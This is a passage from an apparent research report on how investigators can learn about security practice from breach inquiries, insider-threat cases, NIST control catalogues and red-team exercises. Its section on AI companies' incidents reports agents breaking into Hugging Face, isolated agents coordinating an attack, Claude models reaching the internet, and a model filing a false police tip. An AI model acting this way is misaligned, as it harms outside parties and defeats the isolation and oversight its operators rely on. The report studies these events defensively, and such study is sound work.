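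The board never finished that inquiry. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of every advisory committee in the Department of Homeland Security. A memo quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". Greene wrote in September 2025 that the order creating the board was still in force but that the board had no members. By November 2026, after a series of failures at Microsoft, a large bank and two government agencies, Rosenzweig was writing about the board in the past tense (*Quo iisti CSRB?*, 2026). The public had only the organisations' own explanations of what had gone wrong.

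### Reports that lawyers prevent

Many companies never produce a full explanation of a breach, even for themselves. A company that has lost its customers' data expects some of them to sue. Under US law, attorney–client privilege generally lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyer in a lawsuit. The company therefore often has its lawyers hire the technical investigators, hoping a court will treat their findings as part of the legal advice.

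Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the effects of legal privilege in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), drawing on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers may tell investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, or not to write a report at all, and that lawyers limit who in the company can read any written findings. The security team may then have no written account of why its safeguards failed.

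The interviews cannot show what share of breaches this happens in. Privilege also has a serious defence. If every frank remark could end up in front of a jury, staff might tell investigators less, and some companies might choose not to investigate. But the evidence from Schwarcz and his co-authors suggests that the present arrangement loses much of what investigators learn.

Researchers can recover some of what a company's lawyers keep out of writing by carefully interviewing the people who cleaned up after the breach, if their contracts allow them to talk. A company usually has to tell its customers what data it lost but rarely why its safeguards failed, so the missing information is likely to be the most useful.

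### The insiders nobody caught

Every inquiry described so far began because someone discovered a breach. Researchers can study only the malicious insiders who were discovered, and whatever helps an insider stay hidden will be rarer among those cases than among malicious insiders in general. Safeguards designed from known cases may therefore work best against the insiders who are easiest to catch.

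The effect can be large. Suppose that half of all malicious insiders are careless and half are careful, and that an organisation detects 60% of the careless ones but only 6% of the careful ones. The careless share of the known cases is then

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.06) ≈ 91%

A researcher who trusted the known cases would conclude that careful insiders are unusual, when they are in fact half of the total.

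The best-known attempt to go beyond single cases is the collection of insider incidents kept by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, 2012) draws on more than 700 of them. With that many cases, readers are less likely to mistake a spy who lasted for decades, such as Hanssen, for the typical insider. The guide distinguishes fraud, theft of intellectual property and sabotage of computer systems, which tend to involve different people. Saboteurs are often technical staff with a grievance, while people who steal their employer's designs often do so shortly before or after they resign.

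Collecting more cases does not correct the selection bias, however. In the example above, a random sample of 700 known cases would put the careless share at 91%, give or take about two percentage points, and a sample of 7,000 would only estimate the same wrong figure more precisely. A case can be collected only if someone has made it known. A company that quietly dismisses a thief to avoid embarrassment leaves no court record to collect.

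Safeguards can create the patterns that researchers later find. If many companies check what departing employees have downloaded, they will catch more thieves who steal just before they leave than thieves who copied the same files two years earlier. Thieves may really tend to steal just before leaving, but researchers cannot use a count of known cases to separate that tendency from the effect of where companies looked.

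Sorting cases by how they came to light is a partial remedy. The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000 after receiving information about a Russian mole; no safeguard had caught him. The CIA learned that its tools had been stolen because WikiLeaks published them, and its task force admitted that the agency might still not know if the thief had given them to a foreign state instead. Both insiders went undetected until someone outside exposed them, so their cases are better evidence about undetected insiders than cases that an employer's own monitoring found.

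These reports also give reason to doubt that undetected insiders are the careful ones. The inspectors say Hanssen was no "master spy". He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, and in 1993 he introduced himself to a Russian officer in a garage as an FBI agent, which led to a diplomatic protest. He went undetected for over twenty years because few people were looking. An insider can remain unknown through skill or because the employer's safeguards are poor, and the two call for different responses. But two cases aren't enough to conclude that most undetected insiders are like Hanssen.

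Known cases also lack a comparison group. The CIA task force said that the agency would have been equally unaware of the theft of most other data on its mission systems. If much of that data was never stolen, monitoring was missing both where theft occurred and where it did not, so one breach cannot show how much the lack of monitoring raised the risk. Warning signs are hard to assess for the same reason. One supervisor remembered Hanssen as the strangest person he had worked with at the FBI, but investigators who already know the culprit will find his oddities significant, and the inquiry did not count the strange agents who were loyal. Such signs can also point to innocent people, as they did when the FBI long pursued the wrong man, partly because of his "ambiguous and sometimes suspicious behavior".

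These objections apply most strongly to claims about what insiders are like and how common they are. As with interviews, one well-documented case can still show how a safeguard fails. In Aragoncillo's case, a security officer received a specific warning and did not open the log.

### AI companies' accounts of their own incidents

In 2026 AI companies began to publish similar reports about AI agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. By comparison, the inspectors' report on Hanssen came out two and a half years after his arrest.

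METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In terms of the four questions, the rule was isolation, but in practice a large group of agents could coordinate without anyone stopping them. METR also looked into the agents' reasons and concluded that most seemed to want to learn how the test was scored. Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, which gives investigators evidence they lacked with a human insider like Hanssen, whom they had to ask about his motives years later. However, the reasoning an agent writes may not be what drove its behaviour.

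Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so the safeguard that staff believed in did not exist. This admission is valuable, and it came within months. A researcher interested in operational knowledge would also ask who was supposed to check the connection before a test, and whether they usually did.

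In October Anthropic followed with *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered further cases involving real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is an unusually clear answer to the question of what changed, and outsiders will be able to judge the explanation by whether similar incidents stop.

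The October cases show that the selection problem applies to AI agents too. In July, one of Anthropic's models had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police objected to the two months the company took to detect and report it. An AI company that keeps complete records of what its agents do has one advantage over the FBI of 1986. It can learn from one incident what to look for, then search all its earlier records, including those of agents nobody suspected. How far this corrects the selection bias depends on how complete the records are and whether the company recognises an incident that does not resemble the first.

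The greater difficulty is that companies decide what to publish about themselves. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If AI companies' lawyers respond as the lawyers in Schwarcz and his co-authors' interviews did, later accounts will probably be less frank than those published in summer 2026.

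Members of Congress have proposed independent investigators. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey to create a federal board that would examine AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. Two months later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on a proposal backed by both parties. Greene's experience suggests that such a board would need some power to demand evidence. It also suggests that the board would need to be separate enough from the agencies that help during an attack that companies would keep asking those agencies for help.

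## What compliance frameworks say and what they assume

AI companies decide how much to disclose about their own incidents, but the security controls that assessors judge organisations against are published in lists called *compliance frameworks*. Researchers interested in unpublished practice can use a framework to check whether something they heard in an interview is already in print. They can also look for decisions that the framework leaves to the organisation, because organisations seldom share their reasons for those decisions with outsiders.

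The best example here is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue usually called SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as the standard choice for high-security organisations.

### How the catalogue works

NIST sorts security controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and AU for audit. Separation of duties, for example, is AC-5. The numbers show the order in which NIST added the controls to a family, not their priority. Each control starts with a short statement of what the organisation must do, followed by a discussion of its purpose. Organisations may use the discussion as they see fit.

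Many entries also have *enhancements*, which are additions for systems that need more protection. AC-3(2) is the second enhancement to the third access control entry. An organisation that adopts an enhancement must adopt the basic entry too.

Few organisations need the whole catalogue. A *baseline* is a ready-made selection of entries for systems of a given importance. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, lists separation of duties in the moderate and high baselines, so a system that needs only the low baseline can omit it. An *overlay* adjusts a baseline to a particular technology or danger.

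The most useful feature for a researcher is the blanks that each organisation fills in. The entry on failed logins, for instance, requires a limit on consecutive wrong passwords within a certain period, but the organisation chooses both the limit and the period. This is reasonable, because the same numbers would not suit a hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory. However, the assessor then judges the organisation against its own completed version of the requirement. Suppose the company whose engineer has production access requires a second approval only for deleting an entire database. It meets the requirement as it has defined it, even though she could delete every table one at a time without asking anyone.

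### Three entries on insiders

AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to list the duties it wants to separate and to set people's access accordingly. For example, NIST says the staff who administer access should not also administer audits. AU-9, on protecting audit information, requires the organisation to protect logs, log settings and logging tools from unauthorised changes and to alert named staff when it detects one. An enhancement to AU-9 restricts the management of logging to a few chosen people, because people might otherwise interfere with logs of their own actions.

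The systems administrator described this same arrangement to Shlegeris. It has been in print since at least 2020, so hmartyb's complaint about a lack of exposure has some merit here. But the administrator also said that large enough firms have this arrangement, and the catalogue has no information about where a practice is common or practical.

Another enhancement, AU-9(5), requires two people to approve moving or deleting logs. In the invented interview about audit logs, the production team could shorten the retention period so that the system deleted old entries automatically. Nobody would then be deleting logs by hand, so the company could easily decide that the two-person rule does not apply. The basic entry covers log settings, but only against unauthorised changes, and the production team had authorisation. A company could therefore comply with both and keep the gap that Nickolas Sharp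 exploited.

PM-12, the entry on insider-threat programmes, is a single sentence that requires the organisation to have such a programme, with an incident team drawn from several disciplines. The practical advice is in the discussion, where NIST calls human resources records "especially important" because long-running grievances and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. It also advises involving lawyers, because using those records could invade people's privacy. Kennedy's interviewees complained that HR's disciplinary cases often never reach the security team, a problem the catalogue does not mention.

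### Dual authorisation at 3 a.m.

*Dual authorisation*, or two-person control, means that a command runs only after two people approve it. AC-3(2) requires organisations to enforce it for the commands or other actions they choose. According to the accompanying discussion, dual authorisation reduces the risk from insiders and requires two "authorized individuals". Under the same guidance, organisations should consider rotating the duty to prevent collusion, and should consider the danger of delay when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

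AC-3(2) omits almost everything that determines whether the measure works. It does not specify whether the requester counts as one of the two people, or whether an engineer may approve her own manager's command. NIST is stricter about changes to a system's components. Under an enhancement reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both people must have the expertise to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it. AC-3(2) does not require either of these for people who approve privileged commands.

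Nor does the entry cover what the approver sees, which Barrett and his co-authors at Google considered important.

Suppose payments fail at 3 a.m. and the engineer cannot reach a second person. The discussion of dual authorisation does not cover this case, because public safety is not at risk. A separate enhancement, AC-3(10), fits better. It provides for an "audited override" that lets certain staff bypass access restrictions under certain conditions, such as an event that threatens critical business functions. The organisation defines both the staff and the conditions, so one company might allow overrides far more often than another.

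An audited override has to leave a record. A separate entry, AU-6, requires the organisation to review these records but lets it choose how often. A company that wrote "once a year" would satisfy the wording. Hanssen searched the FBI's case system for his own name for years, even though that system also had an audit function.

Each omission can become an interview question:

| What the organisation decides | Question for a practitioner |
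|---|---|
| Which commands need two people | Which command did someone last take off the list, and why? |
| Who may approve | Who approved your last request, and what would have happened if that person had refused? |
| What the approver sees | What was on your screen the last time you approved a command? |
| What happens at 3 a.m. | When did someone last need a second person at night and fail to find one? What did they do? |
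| How the company records exceptions | Who has read the record of that night, and when? |

The questions are about particular events, as in the critical decision method, and a researcher can check most of the answers against a log or a rota. They also avoid a problem with questions like "Do you use dual authorisation?", which a practitioner can truthfully answer yes to without describing what happens in practice.

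Some of the entry's assumptions are not marked by a blank. Two-person control assumes that a dishonest insider would have to recruit an accomplice, which is risky for a human, and that requests arrive slowly enough for someone to read them. NIST extends least privilege to software acting on a user's behalf, so the least privilege entry clearly covers an AI agent. But a company that let one agent approve another's commands under two-person control would be using the word "individuals" beyond its usual meaning, and rotating the approvers would achieve little if they were all copies of the same model.

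### What experienced programmes add

US agencies that handle classified information have had to run insider-threat programmes since an executive order of October 2011. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reprints the order and the minimum standards that followed it. According to NIST's discussion of PM-12, agencies must put a senior official in charge, monitor what staff do on classified computers, train employees, collect relevant information from other offices and assess their own performance.

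The National Insider Threat Task Force, which oversees these programmes, published its *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* in 2018 for agencies that had already met the minimum. It lists 19 elements of a more developed programme. According to ODNI's announcement, *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework Released*, the elements build on best practices from the task force's 2017 guide. The framework is therefore partly a record of what experienced programmes do voluntarily.

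Comparing an element with the minimum standard it extends can show where the standard fell short. The minimum standards require a senior official. The first element, as ClearanceJobs' *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework Released* (2018) reproduces it, covers the same subject but calls for the programme to be a dedicated effort. A plausible explanation is that some agencies had met the standard by giving the programme to an official who was already busy with other work. An interviewer could ask people who worked at such agencies whether this happened and what the official neglected.

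The framework was based on fairly little experience, though. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that only about half a dozen agencies had met a December 2016 deadline to have their programmes in full operation, while the task force was working with about 90. In MeriTalk's own survey, 86% of respondents had some kind of formal programme, so setting one up is evidently much easier than getting it to work fully. Because the task force had so few mature programmes to learn from, the 19 elements probably combine what a handful of agencies had done with what the task force hoped the others would do.

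The framework doesn't bind private companies, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency recommends it to defence contractors. An AI company could also use it, mainly as a list of things to ask a retired programme manager about.

### How an overlay isolates what is new

The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues say this format shows the "diff", a programming term for the changes between two versions of a file. A security engineer who knows the catalogue can skip what she already does and see at once what else is needed to protect an advanced AI model.

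Some of the additions fill in NIST's blanks. For example, the draft partly specifies which commands need two people by requiring dual authorisation for critical operations involving the models that need the highest protection. Each company still decides which operations are critical.

Other additions extend existing categories. Companies already check hardware for tampering by suppliers. The draft treats outside data the same way, because an attacker can plant text that corrupts a model trained on it. All such data must stay in an isolated area until it passes automated checks and a human review. A few requirements, mostly about building construction, have no direct equivalent in the catalogue, so they have their own chapter.

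An overlay also makes omissions easy to count. Version 0.1 changes entries in ten of NIST's 20 families, but not in audit or incident response, the two an AI control researcher would probably look at first. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a company can change its logging much faster than its buildings, so the omission does not mean that the task force considers logs unimportant. Thiergart and colleagues also say that most entries in existing high-security baselines remain necessary.

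However, an overlay keeps the assumptions behind every entry it leaves unchanged. Suppose a company reviews its logs at a frequency that suited a few hundred engineers. If the overlay doesn't change the entry on log review, it won't prompt the company to reconsider that frequency when thousands of agents start producing logs.

### Whether compliance is a show

Many security staff regard compliance as a performance for assessors that has little to do with safety. They could be right because organisations only pretend to follow the rules, or because the rules leave serious gaps even when organisations follow them faithfully.

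*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens et al., 2020) audited three US standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid, for security problems that would remain even if an organisation complied perfectly. It found 148, of varying severity. Experts at organisations that used the standards then assessed 49 of these problems. They confirmed that 36 existed in their own workplaces and judged that another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

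The experts accepted 46 of the 49 problems they assessed, which is strong support for the method, but those 49 were only a third of the total and the result may not hold for the rest. The audit also assumed that organisations treat a standard literally as a checklist. Compliance experts told the researchers that this is common, but an organisation that treats the standard as a minimum might already have fixed some of the problems. Stevens and colleagues also found no clear procedure for reporting a flaw in a standard, so a practitioner who notices one may have nobody to tell.

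The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines whether organisations follow the rules. It compares seven US compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care organisations, and draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concludes that a regime depends on a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more frequent.

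This is decent evidence that compliance is not always just for show, since organisations seem to adopt more safeguards under a well-run regime. But those safeguards may not stop attacks, because a regime could persuade every company in an industry to follow a standard with 148 holes in it. The two studies are compatible, since enforcement can get organisations to follow a standard but can't improve the standard itself. Some practices that frameworks required for years later turned out not to work.

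How a regime verifies compliance matters for the same reason. Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible regimes for AI companies: a mandatory one run by the government, one for companies that sell to federal agencies, and a certificate run by the industry. All three include audits, but only the mandatory regime includes government penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. An audit can establish that a company requires two approvals for a dangerous command, but a tester who submits a suspicious command at the end of the approvers' long shift may discover that they don't read the requests.

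Mitch and colleagues rate the mandatory regime highest for both security and burden on companies. These ratings are their own judgement, because none of the three regimes exists yet.

Auditors are promising people to interview. Someone who has assessed fifty organisations has seen how each filled in the same blank, while most practitioners know only a few employers. An auditor may not name clients, but she could probably say which answers are common and which made her suspicious.

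### NIST and AI agents in late 2026

The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) report that cybersecurity specialists wanted the institute's work on AI to build on existing frameworks and identify what was new. The specialists also said that cybersecurity and AI practitioners share little training and use different terminology. That same month, January 2026, NIST asked the public about the security of AI agents, including possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches. Comments on such federal requests are usually public, so they are another source of practitioners' opinions.

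NIST will identify what is new mainly through a series of overlays on SP 800-53. It published a concept paper in August 2025, and Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that the first overlay would appear as a public draft in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. As of its last update, on 20 October 2026, the only overlay text on the page was a January outline for predictive AI, and there was no draft for agents. The page uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September directs agencies to write that, or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".

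It is also uncertain how far the overlays will treat an agent as a possible threat. Much of NIST's work is about protecting AI systems from attackers. For example, on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

In October, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA published the official guidance closest to AI control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with limited supervision. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. Actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking do not count. The agencies explain that the AI system is the source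 of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system.

They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident but didn't. If companies record near-misses, researchers will be able to study more than the failures serious enough for an outsider to notice.

Most of the advice is established practice. The first of the ten practices, on technical safeguards, contains ten recommendations, and nine of them cite an existing NIST document. This is usually the Cybersecurity Framework, which is shorter and more general than SP 800-53. The exception is the recommendation to give agents instructions that clearly state the task and its limits. But counting citations understates how much is new. The recommendation to restrict communication between agents cites a general entry about protecting networks, yet few companies would have thought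 of it before METR found supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicating with each other. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, a much more pessimistic assumption than most employers make about their staff.

The guidance has gaps like those in the older catalogue. It recommends least privilege for agents but does not specify how much access their tasks need, which is the point Shlegeris and his critics dispute. The agencies also leave a common severity score to future work, so organisations must devise their own criteria for how serious an incident is.

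NIST is planning more detailed guidance. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, summarises a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. The planned work includes updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop, deploy and use a model. Until an overlay for agents appears, security staff at AI companies have to work out these details themselves. Researchers will probably get better answers if they ask now, while those staff still remember why they chose a setting, than if they ask in five years.

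## What red-team accounts can show

A *red team* is a group of people authorised to attack an organisation to test its defences. Red-team members help to write the accounts of their exercises, so these accounts can cover intruders whom nobody caught, which breach reports cannot. The members know what they did and when, so they can point to each moment at which someone could have noticed them and didn't.

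### Scans, tests, exercises and breaches

Suppose the company whose engineer has production access wants to know whether someone could copy its customers' messages. It could run a *vulnerability scan*, in which a program checks its machines for known flaws such as missing updates. The scan lists flaws but provides no information about the people who defend the machines.

In a *penetration test*, specialists try to break in through such flaws. They usually look for as many ways in as they can on an agreed set of machines, and the security team often knows they are coming. The company learns which flaws an attacker could use, but not much about whether anyone would notice.

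In a *red-team exercise*, testers pursue a goal, such as copying the messages, while trying to stay hidden. Most of the defenders don't know about the exercise, so the company finds out whether they spot an intruder, whom they tell and how long they take to act. A real breach tests the same things against an attacker who follows no rules, but the company rarely gets that attacker's notes.

Organisations use these terms loosely. For example, British regulators describe their covert exercises as penetration testing. A researcher should therefore classify each exercise by what the testers did.

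### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023 a red team from CISA broke into a large civilian agency of the US government without warning its defenders. In its July 2024 account, CISA reports that the team remained undetected for about five months. After reaching its main goals, the team switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods to attract attention. It eventually had to tell the agency's security operations centre that it was there.

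The agency's detection tools caught and quarantined several of the red team's programs, including one from the first phishing email, but the defenders did not always read the alerts as part of their daily routine. Some system administrators noticed odd behaviour on their servers and investigated it for weeks. The security operations centre did not know about the investigation, and the agency's incident report did not mention it. The red team could see what the administrators were doing and avoided them.

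Other failures came from how the agency divided work. Its defenders did not monitor one kind of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation did. If an interviewer had asked whether anyone monitored that traffic, the defenders would probably have mistakenly said yes. The security operations centre also could not quickly change its own detection rules, because several IT groups each controlled part of the tools.

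### Two security teams compared

In August 2026 CISA published a comparison of a government body and a water utility that it had tested at the same time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that three of the utility's employees clicked on a malicious link, and that its security staff isolated those employees' computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government body, the red team read the security staff's email and watched alerts about its activity arrive without anyone responding. Thousands of false positives, some of which the tools rated as more serious, had buried the real alerts.

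Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the government body had several security operations centres, whose staff used different tools and could not see each other's alerts. When analysts did examine a genuine alert, they could not find out who owned the affected system or what it was for, so they marked the alert as false. They also had no written procedure for escalating doubtful cases and usually waited. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts need to know their employer well to dismiss an alarm correctly, but these analysts dismissed the alarm without that knowledge.

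*CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from the water sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, concludes that the utility did better because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, not because it had a bigger budget. This is plausible, but two organisations are too few to isolate a cause. At the government body, the red team sent phishing emails from a trusted internal address, an advantage it does not seem to have had at the utility. Paganini's claim that the difference was "entirely about detection and response" is therefore too strong.

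### Thirteen tests of British financial firms

CBEST is a programme in which UK regulators have banks, insurers and other financial firms undergo attacks on their live systems. The rules are in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The firm hires two accredited companies, one to work out who might attack it and how, and another to carry out the attacks. Only a small control group of senior staff may know about the test, and the group must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects that anyone else has found out.

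The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 of these tests. The attackers that testers most often imitated included malicious insiders, states and organised criminals. The testers exploited weaknesses such as poorly tuned monitoring, staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was calling.

The Bank's finding about monitoring matches what CISA saw at the government body. CISA was working in a different country and with a mostly different kind of organisation, so the finding is less likely to be peculiar to one setting. But the Bank does not report how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. It also counts 469 successful tactics without giving the number of attempts, so a reader can't work out how often the defenders succeeded.

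The firms also rated their own threat intelligence (how well they gather and use information about attackers) above target in all four areas assessed. A firm can know a lot about the criminals who might attack it and still have badly tuned alarms, so these ratings don't necessarily mean the firms were overconfident.

### Covert tests at airports

It isn't always clear who won an exercise. According to the headline on Starks's article, the water utility passed, and its staff did stop the first break-in. CISA then arranged for the utility to give the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the break-in. WaterISAC notes that the team used this access to gain full control of the network and reach every employee's email, although the defenders blocked its attempt to reach the systems that control the plant.

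Airport screening is much simpler to score. A tester carries a prohibited item to the checkpoint, and the screeners either find it or don't. In June 2015 ABC News reported, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. News coverage usually gives this as a 95% failure rate, though it is closer to 96%:

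67 / 70 ≈ 95.7%

If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 88% to 99%. Seventy attempts are therefore more than enough to show that screeners missed most of these items, if the leaked figure is right.

The department's inspector general, whose office ran the tests, has never publicly confirmed the 96% failure rate. The public summary of *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes at Airport Security Checkpoints* (2015) withholds the number of tests and the results. In November 2015, then-Inspector General John Roth told Congress that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across eight airports. That description would fit a failure rate of 60% as well as one of 96%.

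The inspector general tested checkpoints again and published another summary in 2017, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness*. It reported weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, again without figures. When ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate had been 80%, the source said that was "in the ballpark". Screening may have improved somewhat in two years, but one leaked count and one vague remark are not enough to establish that, especially since the two rounds may have differed in difficulty.

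Both rounds also measured only what screeners missed. A checkpoint where staff spent an hour searching each bag by hand would therefore score almost perfectly, even though no airport could operate it.

### From "the red team was stopped" to "the defence works"

Now suppose that the screeners had found all 70 items, or that a company's security team had caught its red team on the first day. The organisation would like to conclude that its defence works. That follows only if:

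- the team was at least as skilled as the attackers the organisation is worried about;
- the rules let the team do what those attackers would do;
- the team had as much time as they would have;
- the defenders behaved as they would have on any other day.

Red teams vary widely in skill. Roth told Congress that the airport testers were auditors from the inspector general's office with no special knowledge or training. This makes the reported result worse for the screeners, since a trained smuggler would presumably have done at least as well. But if the screeners had caught the auditors every time, that would have been weak evidence that they could catch more skilled attackers. No red team described here comes close to the skill of the state operations in RAND's top category of attacker.

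Defenders can also become too familiar with a skilled red team's methods. CISA found that the federal agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular methods, so their earlier successes had shown mainly that they could catch those teams. A team that used different methods avoided nearly all of their detection.

Testers are always more restricted than criminals. They can't blackmail an employee or wreck a system that customers depend on, and the law limits how far they may go in testing staff. In CBEST, the firm being tested also approves the attack scenarios, although the regulator oversees the process. CISA adds that regular assessments rarely test routes from one organisation into another, partly because of legal agreements and questions about who owns the network, which give a real attacker no reason to hold back.

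Red teams often run out of time before they run out of ideas. In an earlier exercise that CISA (2023) describes, one phase ended before the team could try a seemingly viable plan for reaching a second sensitive system. If CISA had reported only that the team did not reach this system, readers would have credited its defences. An insider may have far more time than any red team, as Robert Hanssen did at the FBI.

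Whether the defenders behaved normally depends mostly on what they knew. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise at a critical infrastructure organisation in which the red team got in through a serious flaw and promptly reported it so that the organisation could fix it. The defenders then began searching, found much of the team's activity on one part of the network and removed most of its access. They could evidently find an intruder once they had a reason to look, but it is much less certain that they would have started looking without the warning.

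The same exercise also shows that a red team's success does not necessarily mean the defence failed. After several weeks, the team and its contacts at the organisation agreed that the defenders should stand down and only report what they saw, so that the test could continue. The team's later progress is therefore little evidence of whether the defenders could have stopped it.

Even if all four conditions hold, a single exercise is a small sample. If attempts are independent, an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 5% of the time, a team would have to fail 59 times in a row. That many attempts is feasible for airport testers but not for a red team that needs three months for one exercise.

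A single success is more informative than a failure, because it proves that at least one route was open. Most of the limits on a red team make it harder to succeed, so a failure may reflect those limits rather than a strong safeguard. A success despite them is stronger evidence of a weakness, unless the organisation helped the team. Researchers will therefore usually learn more from accounts of how a team got past a safeguard than from accounts of how a safeguard held.

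### Whose exercises reach the public

Published accounts cover a small and unusual selection of red-team exercises. Starks calls the August 2026 account rare and notes that CISA has published few others since its first in 2023. Both organisations in that account had asked to be tested, and Bennet (2026) says in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that CISA worked with both on the text. An organisation that volunteers for an attack probably takes security more seriously than most, or has more reason to worry. CISA may also prefer to publish exercises with a clear lesson, and the lesson is clearer when two organisations get opposite results than when both do moderately well.

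CBEST avoids some of this, because regulators choose most of the firms. But until 2023 only the participating firms received the results, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), and the public versions are summaries that don't name any firms. The airport figures were selected differently, because someone chose to leak them, and a 96% failure rate is much more likely to be leaked than a 30% one.

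A researcher who can reach the people who ran an exercise should therefore begin by asking how many others they ran in the same period, and why they published this one. The rest of the questions can be about particular moments in the exercise:

- What did you want to try that the rules or the schedule prevented?
- Who knew about the test, and when did each of them find out?
- Did anyone help you or tell the defenders to stop?
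- Where did the defenders come closest to catching you, and what made them give up?
- What did the organisation ask you to leave out?
- Has anyone repeated the test since?

It also helps to ask how the team knows what the defenders did. CISA staged 13 events at the critical infrastructure organisation to provoke a reaction, but says it could not fully see the responses and had nobody assigned to assess them. In one event, the team ran simulated ransomware on several workstations. Two of the nine users reported it. Five probably just restarted their computers, and another kept closing the program and went on working. The team could not tell why people responded as they did, but a few short interviews might have shown whether they hadn't recognised the danger or hadn't known whom to call.

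In another event, the team created new administrator accounts and no alert appeared, because someone had disabled the alert for that action. The organisation switched it back on, and it appeared when the team repeated the action. CISA does not explain who had disabled the alert or why, which is what a researcher would most want to know.

The same questions apply to tests of AI companies. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in one company's internal monitoring. The defenders' side of such a test is especially worth recording, because a company can fix a software gap within days but may take much longer to change a routine in which nobody reads the alerts.

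## Telling sound practice from habit

A red team can show that a safeguard fails, but no red team has tested most of what practitioners tell researchers. *Validation* means checking whether a reported practice exists as described and whether it achieves its purpose. It helps to split this into three questions:

1. Does the practice exist as described?
2. Does it work?
3. Does it work for the reason given?

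Suppose an insider-threat team says that it always calls an employee's manager before opening a case, and that these calls clear up most false alarms because managers know what their staff are working on. The team may actually call only when it isn't busy. If it does always call, managers may vouch for guilty employees as readily as for innocent ones. If the calls do help, it may be because investigators check an alarm more carefully when they know they will have to explain it to a manager. In that case, a company that replaced the call with an automatic lookup of the employee's assignments would lose the benefit.

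### Agreement about passwords

When many practitioners describe the same practice, that is good evidence that it exists, because they have done it themselves and seen colleagues do it. They usually have not seen whether it works, since the harm it should prevent is rare or hidden.

For decades, organisations made their staff change passwords every few months so that a thief who had stolen one would lose access. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) described the practice as "nearly universally accepted" and pointed out that nobody had measured whether it kept thieves out.

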